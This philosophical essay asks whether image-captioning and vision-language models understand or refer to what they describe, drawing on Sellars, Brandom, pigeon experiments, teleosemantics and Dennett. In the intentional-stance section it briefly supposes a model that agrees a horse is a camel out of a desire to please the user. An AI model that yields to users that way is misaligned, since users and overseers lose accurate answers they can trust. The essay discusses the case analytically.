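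Sellars defended words such as "necessarily" and "would have", which many empiricists distrusted because they don't stand for anything we can observe. He replied that describing depends on them. Anyone who calls a wire copper, for example, accepts that it would carry a current if somebody connected it to a battery. On this view, nobody could learn to describe things before having the means to explain them.

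Brandom (2008), who took from Sellars the idea that applying a label is not yet describing, complains that philosophers have long treated using a concept as a kind of classifying. He imagines an attic full of boxes with red, yellow and green stickers. We could sort the boxes by sticker without a mistake and learn only that boxes with the same colour sticker have something in common. Once we find out that the owner wants to throw away the red ones and keep the green ones, the stickers describe the boxes.

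### The parrot

Someone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it might never make a mistake. Brandom points out that the parrot still doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet", or as a reason to accept "That's coloured". In his view, grasping a concept means knowing in practice which claims follow from applying it and which claims imply that it applies. A person can have this know-how without being able to state any rules.

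As Brandom reads Sellars, an observer must reliably respond differently to different things, as parrots and some artifacts also do, and must grasp the inferences involving the words it applies. The captioning networks of 2014 could respond to pictures of horses with the word "horse" but could do nothing further with it. A language model trained only on text can answer many questions about what follows from "horse" but can't pick out a horse. Current vision-language models can pick out horses and answer such questions.

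The 2014 decoder's probabilities for the next word add up to 1, but this doesn't show that it treated "horse" as ruling out "camel". If "horse" rises from 0.6 to 0.8, all the other words together fall from 0.4 to 0.2. "Camel" will usually fall with them, but so will "animal", even though a horse is an animal. A word can lose probability because another word has become more likely to come next, whether or not both could be true of the same creature.

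### What the caption commits a describer to

Here is some of what "a man riding a horse along a beach" brings with it:

| Relation | Examples | What a describer who grasps the caption can do |
|---|---|---|
| The caption implies | A man is on an animal. The horse is carrying him. | Accept these without another look, and withdraw the caption if one proves false |
| The caption excludes | He is leading the horse on foot. The animal is a camel. | Refuse to assert both, and work out which to give up |
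| The caption is evidence for | The horse is used to people. There are hoofprints behind it. | Expect these, but give them up without giving up the caption |
| The caption follows from | A man is galloping a mare along a beach. | Offer this as a reason when someone asks for one |

When an expectation based on a caption proves wrong, the caption is false if it implied the expectation, but not necessarily if it was only evidence for it. The caption is false if the man is standing on the sand, but it can be kept if there are no hoofprints, since the waves may have washed them away. A describer who withdrew the caption in both cases, or in neither, would not have understood it.

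Exclusion can also be used to define implication. Write *I*(*p*) for the set of claims that *p* excludes. Then:

*p* implies *q* if *I*(*q*) ⊆ *I*(*p*)

Let *p* be the caption and *q* be "a man is on an animal". Both exclude "the man is on foot", but only the caption excludes "the man's mount is a camel". So the caption implies that a man is on an animal, but not the reverse. The parrot accepts any combination of sentences, so *I* is empty for everything it says. By this definition each of its sentences implies all the others, so the differences between them don't affect what they imply.

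The view can't require someone to know all the implications of a sentence, because nobody does. A four-year-old who doesn't know that horses are mammals can still describe our photograph. Understanding must therefore come in degrees, and neither Sellars nor his followers can say exactly how many implications are enough. The most telling implications are probably those that distinguish a caption from similar ones. Someone who can't see that "he is riding the horse" rules out "he is walking beside it" hardly understands riding, even if they know that horses are mammals.

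### Pigeons that sort photographs

Psychologists have taught real birds a skill like the parrot's. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland taught pigeons to peck a key only when a photograph contained people. The people varied in number, clothing and position. The pigeons learned quickly and also sorted photographs they had never seen.

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended the method to trees, water and one particular woman. They divided eleven pigeons among the three tasks and showed each bird 80 slides a day, about half of them with the target. Pecking at those slides sometimes brought food, and pecking at the others never did. The water ranged from the Atlantic seen from the air to small puddles, and some of the slides without water showed ice or other shiny things. After about 75 sessions, the birds had ten sessions with only new pictures.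 The researchers scored each session as

ρ = *U* / (*n*₊ × *n*₋)

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of pictures with and without the target, and *U* counts the pairs, one picture of each sort, in which the bird pecked faster at the one with the target. A bird that guesses scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The average of the birds' median scores was 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman. At least three of the four birds in the tree experiment even correctly rejected a photograph of celery. Herrnstein and his colleagues concluded that the pigeons' principles of classification came close to ours, at least in complexity.

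Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995), in *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, tested whether pigeons could sort pictures by style instead of by object. According to Vokey and Tangen's *Learning an Artist's Style*, each pigeon learned to tell ten Monets from ten Picassos in 6 to 22 rounds of training. The birds could still do it when the paintings were grey or blurred, so neither colour nor sharp edges alone explained their success. They did less well when the paintings were upside down. They also sorted new paintings by both artists, and birds trained to peck at Monets tended to prefer other impressionists to cubists such as Braque.

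Researchers disagree about whether such results show concepts or only skilled discrimination. Watanabe (2001), in *Van Gogh, Chagall and pigeons*, tested people as well as pigeons on paintings broken up into mosaics, and judged the birds' visual cognition comparable to ours. Vokey and Tangen suspected that something much simpler would do, and built a program to find out. It received random squares from the same paintings, each a vector *x* of 30,000 pixel values. From 200 of these it extracted a set of component images, in order of how much of the variation each accounts for. If the columns of a matrix *U* are the first few components, then

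*p* = *U*ᵀ*x*

gives the amount of each component in a square, and the program chose between Monet and Picasso from a weighted sum of those amounts. Its accuracy levelled off at about eight components. It reproduced the pigeons' results with grey, blurred and inverted paintings, and with painters it had not met in training.

The program makes the pigeons' success poor evidence for a concept of cubism, though it doesn't prove that pigeons work the same way. *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2012) reports that bees can learn the task too. *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* notes that sorting into only two groups is also unusually easy to do by shortcuts, and its monkeys had to choose among four.

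The photographs of people provide stronger evidence in the birds' favour. When researchers in Vienna repeated that experiment with four pigeons, the two that got food for pictures of people still pecked correctly when a new person appeared against a background they had learned to reject, so they were evidently responding to something about the person. But when the researchers cut the photographs into pieces and scrambled them, the birds seemed to rely more on small local features, including colour, than on the shape of a human figure.

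It is also unclear whether a pigeon sees a photograph as a picture of anything. Weisman and Spetch, in *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects*, note that engineers design photographs for human eyes, which have three classes of colour receptor, while birds have at least four. In one experiment they describe, only one of six pigeons learned to tell slides of one pigeon from slides of another, although pigeons readily told live ones apart. Similarly, a captioning network's success at sorting pictures of horses doesn't show that its states are about horses.

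The dispute is partly over the word "concept". Herrnstein and his colleagues meant a class that an animal can extend to new cases, and the pigeons clearly had that. For Sellars, a concept must be connected to other concepts by implication, and better sorting would not supply those connections. Pecking may bring the bird food, but the experimenters chose that consequence and could just as easily have attached it to the other pictures. Anderson, Parra and colleagues (2020), in *Pigeon nidopallium caudolaterale, entopallium, and mesopallium ventrolaterale neural responses during categorisation*, recorded from pigeons' brains during the Monet and Picasso task. In the area that corresponds to our prefrontal cortex, activity reflected categories based on reward. No bird in these experiments had to act on what follows from a person being in the picture, such as that the person might move.

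### Follow-up questions

A current vision-language model can caption the beach photograph and then answer questions about whether the man is on foot, what is holding him up, and how one could tell. The ten models in Li and colleagues' November 2025 benchmark correctly answered most questions about entailment and actions, whereas the parrot couldn't attempt any of them.

Brandom's account requires practical mastery of inferences, much as Wittgenstein treated understanding as an ability. If a model reliably separates good inferences from bad ones over a wide range of cases, someone who holds this view can't require something further inside the model without changing the view. One objection is that such a model is still like a parrot, with more trained responses, because it has only learned to respond to "Is there an animal?" as well as to the picture. This might be right about a model that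 could only repeat answers from its training data, but answering a new question about a new picture takes more than a stored response.

It is harder to show that the model is inferring anything from its caption. When it answers that there is an animal on the beach, it may have processed the image again. Taking the image away and leaving the caption would test the inference, but a language model could pass that test from text alone. We need to test whether the model reasons with the same word it applies to the picture. If we replace the horse in the image with a camel, the answers that depended on the caption should change too. Camels walk on soft pads, so a model that now outputs "camel" but still predicts hoofprints has failed to connect its label to its inferences.

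Brandom also describes making a claim as part of giving and asking for reasons, and someone who makes a claim takes on a responsibility to defend it or withdraw it. A model can behave this way within a conversation. But if it outputs "horse" in one conversation and "donkey" in another about the same photograph, nothing requires the two answers to be reconciled, whereas a person who had said both would owe us an explanation. It isn't obvious whether a model's commitment would belong to the weights, which produced both captions, or to the single conversation, which contains only one.

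### Being answerable to the scene

John Haugeland thought that understanding took more than the right inferences. *The Prospects for AI*, lecture notes from Lancaster University, summarises examples from his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*. We need to know about raincoats and bathtubs to tell which was wet in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". In another example, a man called Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then comes loose and throws him on his back, where he proudly sees the moon restored to the sky. To get the joke, a reader has to follow Khoja's mistaken view of the situation as it changes.

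Current language models handle sentences and stories like these well. Haugeland's last point, that computers "don't give a damn", is harder to test. In his view, they have no sense of self that events in a story or a conversation could enlarge or diminish. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies this to language models and argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. The article rejects "additive" theories, which treat care as an extra part that engineers could add to a system that already understood.

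Brian Cantwell Smith made a related argument in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment*. He separates reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which is deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He expected AI to produce world-changing reckoning systems, but said that nothing in AI as then conceived came close to judgment. According to Philosophy Now's article on the book, more computing power wouldn't help because Smith located the barrier in how algorithms engage with the world. A system with judgment defers to the world, treating its own description as open to correction by the facts.

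This fits Smith's earlier idea, as described in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), that representation lies in a "middle distance" between direct causal coupling and total irrelevance. The horse and the camera are coupled while light from the horse is striking the sensor. The horse may be back in its stable by the time anyone reads the caption, but the caption is still about that horse. A describer has to keep track of the difference between the horse and the signals received from it.

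Some of this can be tested. Suppose someone tells the model, credibly, that the beach is a painted backdrop in a studio. The pixels are the same as before, but a describer that answers to the scene should withdraw "along a beach". Or suppose a user objects that the animal is a camel. If it is, the model should change its caption and whatever depended on it. If it is plainly a horse, the model should keep the caption and point to the reasons. What matters is the difference between the two cases:

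*D* = *P*(revises | caption false, challenged) − *P*(revises | caption true, challenged)

A model that always gives in scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that never gives in scores 0 − 0 = 0, because neither model's response depends on whether the caption is true. If a model revised 90 of 100 false captions and 20 of 100 true ones, *D* would be 0.7. It would be better still if the model sometimes corrected itself before anyone objected, for example after enlarging part of the picture.

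A high *D* would be a good reason to say that correction under challenge is already a form of answerability. Children learn to answer for what they say partly because adults challenge them, and adults mostly look for the same behaviour when they hold a colleague answerable. But the challenge has to work as a reason, as "Look at the hump" does by giving a describer grounds for changing one particular claim. Withholding food also changes which pictures a pigeon pecks at, but the bird learns nothing about why it was wrong.

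Haugeland could reply that the model revises because training made revising likely, and that it has nothing at stake if a caption is wrong. However, a bored clerk who captions photographs for a living may not care whether the animal is a horse, and we would still say that the clerk understood the caption. Haugeland could answer that the clerk cares about other things, and that no one without the capacity to care could understand anything. That may be so, but it needs an argument that doesn't start from the caption, because the clerk's other concerns play no visible part in it. Having something at stake is clearly not sufficient, since the hungry pigeons in the 1976 experiments had a lot at stake with each picture and weren't describing it.

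Smith's standard is higher still. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment*, calls Smith's conception of judgment highly idealized. Pamuk allows that it may suit a definition of intelligence but doubts that it settles when people should use AI. Ethical commitment also seems a lot to require for reporting that a man is riding a horse. It is more reasonable to require that a describer correct its report when the scene contradicts it, and machines might do that without meeting Smith's standard. An article in Epoché Magazine (2023) suggests, more hopefully, that computers might eventually be made to give a damn if their designers strengthened their capacity to heed limits, time and a complex world.

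A model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations keeps a correction only until the conversation ends. It will approach a photograph in the next conversation exactly as it approached the first, whereas a person who is told they mistook a camel for a horse will probably look harder at the next photograph. Engineers can give the model a memory or train it on its mistakes, and the larger system would then retain the correction.

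## The view that a network's words refer through their causal history

In 1981 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant crawling across sand and leaving a trail that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam held that the trail doesn't depict Churchill, since the ant has never seen him and didn't mean to draw him. The same would be true if the trail had spelled out Churchill's name. Someone who found the trail could use it as a picture of Churchill, but then the finder would be the one connecting it to him.

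If a cartoonist had scratched an identical line with a stick, it would be a picture of Churchill. The two lines differ only in how they came about. Several philosophers think a network's words can be about things for a similar reason. On their view, "horse" in our caption refers to horses because horses played the right part in the training that led the network to output the word.

### From symbols to vectors

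In 1990, Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, which asks how the symbols in a computer could have meanings of their own, and not only the meanings that people read into them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters, never to the things the words refer to.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the same problem arises for networks that compute with vectors. A language model's vector for "horse" reflects which other words occur near that word. The vector is a list of numbers related to other lists, and it is no more connected to horses than a character in the dictionary is. To solve the problem, a network would need referential grounding, the connection that makes an internal state or a word stand for a thing in the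 world.

Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols to the senses, partly through detectors for the features that members of a category share. He expected neural networks to supply these detectors, and a captioning network seems to have them. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that connecting symbols to detectors only links one representation to another. For example, Karpathy and Fei-Fei's network matched the vector for "horse" with the vector for a region of a photograph, but the match did not settle what made the second vector stand for a horse.

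### Likeness and correlation

*A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) argues against the view that vectors refer to things by resembling them, because resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If a single matrix *A* converts image vectors into the vectors of their captions, so that *Av* ≈ *s*, the two sets of vectors have a similar arrangement, and perhaps both mirror the arrangement of things in the world. But resemblance isn't necessary, since the word "horse" refers to horses without looking like one. It isn't sufficient either, since a street plan of one town built on a grid may fit another town just as well, yet it is a map only of the town the surveyor measured.

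Correlation does no better by itself. Suppose 2% of a network's photographs show horses, and that horses appear in 90% of the photographs that activate some internal state *r*. Then

*P*(horse | *r*) = 0.9 > *P*(horse) = 0.02

so *r* carries information about horses, much as smoke carries information about fire. But *r* also raises the probability of a saddle, a fence and daylight, and it is hardly about all of them. Every effect carries information about its causes, so if this were enough for representation, almost everything would represent something.

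Correlation alone also cannot explain how a network's word can be wrong. If a network outputs "donkey" for small grey horses as well as donkeys, the internal state that produces the word correlates with the presence of either animal. If the word referred to whatever that state correlates with, calling a small grey horse a "donkey" would be correct.

### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on a family of theories, called teleosemantic, that explain aboutness through function. On their account, an internal state represents something if it meets two conditions:

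1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information, which the system uses.

The second condition makes error possible. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but we have hearts because pumping kept our ancestors alive. Pumping is therefore their function, so a heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned, while one that pumps silently has not. Similarly, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. In the Kanizsa illusion, three discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't there, and these neurons may fire although there is no edge. They then misrepresent the scene, because they aren't doing what evolution selected them to do.

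A captioning network starts with random weights. Suppose one of its states happens to be slightly more active for pictures of horses and slightly raises the probability of "horse". Annotators wrote "horse" under those pictures, so raising that probability lowers the loss, and training strengthens both the state's response to the pictures and its effect on the word. The state persists because its activity correlated with horses. If a donkey later activates it, the state is wrong in the same sense as the neurons in the illusion. A selection theory can therefore explain the case of the small grey horse, which correlation alone couldn't.

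However, the loss rewards matching an annotator's word, whether or not there was a horse. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by distinguishing a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so, such as giving accurate descriptions. Their clearest example is preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare two outputs and the model learns to favour the one they prefer. If someone looks at our photograph and prefers "riding a horse" to "riding a camel" because it is true, the model's success depends on which animal was there. The model needn't be right every time, as long as training selected its states because they helped it to be right.

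Grindrod objected in 2024 that preference tuning is too marginal to give a model intentionality, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states represent anything is separate from how impressive its outputs are, and that many simple animals have states that represent things. They also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough to give a model such states. Training favours compact ways of predicting many different sentences, and tracking the situation the sentences describe may take fewer weights than memorising them. The best evidence comes from narrow domains, such as a 2023 finding that a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello had developed states that tracked the board.

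### Why a camera doesn't settle it

If this view is right, a network can refer to horses without processing an image. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because what they have heard and read goes back to people who have. A language model's training text goes back to people who have ridden horses, and Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the model as another link in that chain.

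Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that taking images as input isn't sufficient either. In a later summary, they write that such a model needs the right learning history "to represent more than patterns in pixel space". Their example is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions by contrastive training. They doubt that this training gave its states any function beyond matching. In Flamingo, a 2022 model, engineers attached image processing to a language model whose weights they kept fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this added nothing to whatever reference the language model already had.

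Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate the worry about pixels with a detector whose light blinks when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. Strictly, the detector responds to a very complicated property of the pixel values, which they call *S*. In training, *S* and stop signs occurred together. But someone can stop the light from blinking by changing a photograph in ways that no person would notice, because the change removes *S* but leaves the stop sign.

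This doesn't prove that the detector represents only *S*. People recognise horses by patterns of light on the retina, and a good disguise can produce one without the other, but we see horses, not the patterns. Likewise, the detector may represent stop signs and use *S* to find them. To say so, however, we need a reason to count its response to the altered photograph as a mistake, which the condition about selection is meant to provide.

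Coelho Mollo and Millière are probably too hard on CLIP. If a network can acquire the function of tracking an Othello board because the board explains which moves the players made, CLIP can acquire the function of tracking horses, because horses explain why people wrote "horse". The case for "riding" is much weaker, because CLIP can usually pick the right caption without checking who is on top of what. Their verdict on Flamingo also doesn't extend to Qwen3-VL, whose makers trained the image encoder and the language model together, so the states that process its images have their own history of selection.

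Harnad, in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), rejects the claim that text could be enough. He agrees that people learn most words through other words, and reports that about 1,000 grounded words could define all the others in a dictionary. But those 1,000 need direct grounding, which he takes to be the ability to recognise and manipulate the things they name. A captioning network can recognise horses in pictures but can't handle a real one. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a body is necessary, but they find it significant that some newer models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and a robot's movements together. Training then selects states because they help the robot succeed at physical tasks.

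### Class 949

The caption is an awkward test of these theories because its English words already have a meaning. Chen and colleagues discuss a simpler case, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Given a picture of a strawberry, it outputs "class 949", a label with no obvious link to fruit. Anyone who thinks that history matters would look for the label's meaning in the classifier's training, where the photographs for class 949 showed strawberries and the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries.

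The photographs connect the network causally to strawberries, because light from real strawberries produced them. But each picture also showed something red, something edible, and perhaps a bowl. The labellers determined that the class was for strawberries rather than for one of these other things. If they had sorted the same pictures by colour, training would have produced a class for red things. They also set the standard for mistakes, which is why "class 949" is wrong for a red ball.

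The labellers did all this before the trained classifier produced any output. Suppose everyone then lost the list that pairs the numbers with English words. Nobody could read the classifier's answers, but if the selection theory is right, 949 would still stand for strawberries. A line on a map would not keep its meaning if nobody could read it.

Training connects the word "horse" with horses in general, but it can't determine which horse a caption is about. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Its internal state would have been exactly the same if it had talked to another, very similar Alex, but one might still say that it understands only the Alex it has met. Likewise, the horse on our beach might have a twin that would have produced the same pixels, but the light that entered the camera connects the caption with one animal.

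### Meaning from outside the network

Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that what a state or word is about depends partly on things outside the system that has it. They compare looking for content in a network's weights to looking for a banknote's value in its fibres. The value depends on how people use the note, so examining the fibres cannot reveal it.

Cappelen and Dever start from Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and it passes along a chain of speakers, each of whom intends to use it for the same person as the speaker before. Someone at the end of the chain can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he was a physicist. A network has no such intentions, so Cappelen and Dever look for a more general pattern that could fit both humans and machines. They propose that training against labelled cases fixes what a network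 represents, much as naming fixes what a person's name refers to. In their main example, a bank's program represents the property of being a high credit risk because its trainers scored it against cases that people had labelled "high risk".

On these views, two identical networks with different histories can differ in what they refer to. Cappelen and Dever consider a network that someone emails to Austin after it has learned to recognise ducks in Oslo. The copy plausibly still represents ducks, because its weights come from the original's training. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. They conclude that its states represent nothing, although it would caption every photograph exactly as the trained model does. Some people will take this as a reason to reject these views. The alternative is to identify a state's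 function with what it does for the system now, as Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, but then we need another way to decide which of its effects count as mistakes.

What someone's words refer to also depends on other speakers. In 1979 Tyler Burge described a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge argued that the man had a false belief about arthritis all along, because he shared the concept with a community whose experts knew more than he did. Patrick Butlin applies this idea to AI in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). He thinks a chatbot could share our concepts through language, even without perceiving what they apply to, but only if it performs tasks that concern the world beyond language rather than merely continuing text.

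On Butlin's view, it isn't obvious whether the words of the 2014 captioning networks referred to things in the world. Their task was to describe what photographs showed, but training scored them on matching an annotator's sentence. The words of a current model that tells a user whether the horse in a photograph is wearing a saddle are better candidates for reference. Butlin's view would also explain how the model, like many people, could refer to Arabian horses while often failing to tell them from other breeds.

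### If every horse stands on grass

Suppose that every training photograph of a horse also shows grass, and that no other photograph does. Some state in the network becomes active for all these pictures and makes "horse" more likely. It might stand for horses, for grass, for the two together, or for either. Here is when a state that perfectly tracked each of these would be active:

| Photograph | Horse | Grass | Horse and grass | Horse or grass |
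|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in a meadow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty street | No | No | No | No |
| Horse on a beach | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Empty meadow | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The training photographs are all like those in the first two rows, where the four columns agree, so the loss is the same whichever column the network's output follows. If the training set also included empty meadows, a network that output "horse" for them would have a higher loss, which would count against "grass" and "horse or grass". Separating "horse" from "horse and grass" requires pictures of horses without grass, and a few may not be enough. Suppose one horse photograph in a thousand was taken on a beach, and a network that relies on grass gives "horse" a probability of 0.001 there. That adds about 6.9 to the loss for that picture, but less than 0.007 to the average over the thousand.

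After training, we could give the network the beach and the empty meadow, and its responses to the two would identify one column. That would tell us what activates the state. It wouldn't yet tell us what the state is about, because a state that stands for horses might fail to detect one on a beach. Theories of content give different answers:

- Fred Dretske's early theory looked at the information that a state carried while the system was learning, and counted later mismatches as errors. Here all four candidates fit the learning period equally well, so the theory can't choose.
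- Jerry Fodor asked which connection depends on which. If horses activate the state only because they come with grass, while grass would activate it anyway, the state is about grass.
- Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan both appeal to selection but disagree about a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. For Neander, the frog's visual state is about something small, dark and moving, because that is what its visual system responds to. For Millikan, it is about food, because the snap helps the frog only if it catches food.

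On Neander's approach, a state that responds to grass is about grass, while Millikan's approach suggests that it is about horses. If the horse had been missing from the meadow, the annotator would have written a different caption, and predicting "horse" would have raised the loss. If only the grass had been missing, the annotator would still have written "horse". So the horse explains why the state was useful in training, even though grass was present every time. Millikan's answer is better if we want to say that the network makes a mistake when it misses the horse on our beach, and Neander's is better if we want to predict what the network will do.

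Cappelen and Dever face a similar choice. The content might be the property that the labelled cases in fact share, or the one that the labellers had in mind. The shared property can't separate horses from horses on grass. And if an annotator carelessly labels three donkeys "horse", the shared property becomes "a horse or one of those three donkeys". Using the property the labellers had in mind avoids both problems. Where several theories remain, Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the one that would give us, the interpreters, the most knowledge, and they accept that the best choice can depend on where we use the system. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to show that a network's states are about horses regardless of its interpreters.

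Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about finding one exact content are misguided, because a theory of representation should explain how a system works, and it can do so without settling every such question. They also suggest that a network's states may represent things people have no concept for. The state in our example might stand for something like a horse-and-meadow pattern, for which "horse" is only a rough translation.

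### Intentions and borrowed aims

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two castaways on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their English, and starts answering in place of one of them. It has never seen a coconut or anything else they write about. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus doesn't intend to communicate anything with the words it uses. They predicted it would fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly.

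Bender and Koller aimed their argument at systems trained on text alone, and they allowed that other data might help. A captioning network is also trained on images, but it still doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. If a sentence has meaning only when a speaker means something by it, the network's caption has no meaning of its own. But an intention to tell someone about a horse is already about a horse, so intentions can't be the source of all aboutness. Neurons can also represent edges with no intention to communicate. The argument from intentions is therefore much stronger against saying that the network asserts something than against saying that its states represent horses.

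*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved. Selection theories became credible by explaining animals that couldn't speak, whose states helped them to feed and flee. Training selects a language model's states for producing adequate language, and the people who rate its answers supply the connection with the world. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows this connection and doesn't have one of its own. He also maintains that "Concepts about grounding are not grounding" and that any theory of grounding produces only further descriptions.

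The last point isn't a serious objection, since a theory of digestion can be true of stomachs without digesting anything. The point about raters is more serious. It resembles the case of horses and grass, because what is true and what raters approve of nearly always go together in training. If every rater mistook mules for horses, training would reward the network for making the same mistake, so perhaps its state stands for whatever raters call a horse. But a child learns "horse" from parents who might also confuse mules with horses, and we usually say that the parents and child are both wrong about the mule, not that the child's word refers to whatever the parents would call a horse.

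A broader objection is that the trainers' aims can give a network only derived aboutness. Engineers wanted a network that describes photographs, so they decided what would count as success. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, Wojciech Kryszak asks how such a network differs in principle from an industrial controller, which people also tune until it works. Coelho Mollo and Millière would separate two kinds of dependence on people. The network depended on people to acquire its states, but that doesn't mean those states depend on anyone's interpretation to be about something now. Similarly, a guide dog's trainer decides that stopping at kerbs counts as success, but the dog's recognition of a kerb doesn't depend on the trainer's interpretation to be about kerbs.

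The comparison with the dog is imperfect, because the dog could see and had needs of its own before anyone trained it. A thermostat is a harder case because it seems to meet both conditions. Its sensor carries information about temperature, manufacturers kept the design for that reason, and the thermostat uses the information to switch the heating on. A selection theorist can add a requirement, for example that the system must have learned the connection itself, which a captioning network did and an ordinary thermostat didn't. Or the theorist can accept that both have aboutness, though the thermostat's is very simple.

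### Referring without understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a population of neurons can represent an edge without understanding edges or knowing anything about them. They expect the same of a network's states, and they don't claim that networks understand anything. Chen and colleagues know of no general account on which the right causal history is enough for understanding.

The beach photograph illustrates the gap. Suppose a network has one state that refers to men, another that refers to horses and a third that refers to riding, each with the right causal history. The network could still output "a horse riding a man along a beach", and every word in that caption would refer to the same thing as it does in ours.

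## The view that the right abilities are enough

On an ability-based account, when a network mistakenly outputs "a horse riding a man along a beach", its failure to understand consists in errors like this one. If it had the right abilities, it would understand the scene, regardless of where its words came from.

### Turing's game and Wittgenstein's technique

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of performance. He thought that trying to answer the question by studying how people ordinarily use the word "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll. In his game, a judge exchanges written notes with a person and a computer, both hidden, and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as in a similar game where a man tries to pass as a woman.

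He also compared the game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. An examiner could similarly ask whether "leading" would do as well as "riding" in our caption.

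In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compared understanding to mastering a technique. Chen and colleagues connect this with his idea that the meaning of a word is its use. On this view, someone understands "bottle" when they can use the word appropriately in different contexts, and they don't need any particular representation in their head to do so. Wittgenstein also remarked that we say only of human beings, and things like them, that they think, so he might not have applied this account to a network.

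### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett explained in more detail how a pattern of behaviour could amount to having beliefs. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips.

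When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we expect a chess program not to take our knight because we assume it knows that it would then lose its rook.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it really is a believer. But the attribution must yield predictions we could not already make. Dennett could predict that the lectern in his lecture room will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but he already knew that it would stay put. To apply his account to a captioning network, we should therefore ask whether attributing beliefs about the scene predicts the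 network's behaviour better than any simpler description does.

Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals, often works for current vision-language models. Predicting one token by doing the network's arithmetic could take billions of multiplications. If we instead suppose that the model has registered a man on a horse and aims to answer truthfully, we can immediately predict that it will answer "no" if someone asks whether the man's feet are on the sand. We can't predict its exact words, but Dennett points out that we can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech either, even when we know which side the politician will take.

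The case that the 2014 networks understood scenes is much weaker. Their captions often repeated training sentences word for word, so we can predict much of what they did by assuming they output captions from similar training photographs, without attributing beliefs to them.

Someone who takes the intentional stance attributes desires as well as beliefs, so more than one interpretation can fit the same behavior. Suppose a user insists that the horse in a picture is a camel, and the model agrees. The model may have had only a weak belief that the animal was a horse, or a firm belief and a stronger desire to please. When nobody expresses an opinion, we would expect its captions to vary if the belief was weak and to include "horse" every time if it was firm. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may sometimes predict equally well, and he thinks that in those cases there is no further fact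 about which is right.

### Two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes* (1992), Dennett describes a regularity that nobody can explain without mentioning meaning. A copper wire joins two boxes. The first has buttons *a* and *b*, and the second has a red, a green and an amber light. When scientists press *a*, the red light flashes, and when they press *b*, the green one does. Each press sends 10,000 bits down the wire, in a different pattern every time. If the scientists change one bit before it arrives, the amber light usually flashes instead. They find a computer in each box and can trace every step from a particular string of bits to a particular light. But they can't examine a new string and tell which light it will turn on, or say what the strings that turn on the red light have in common.

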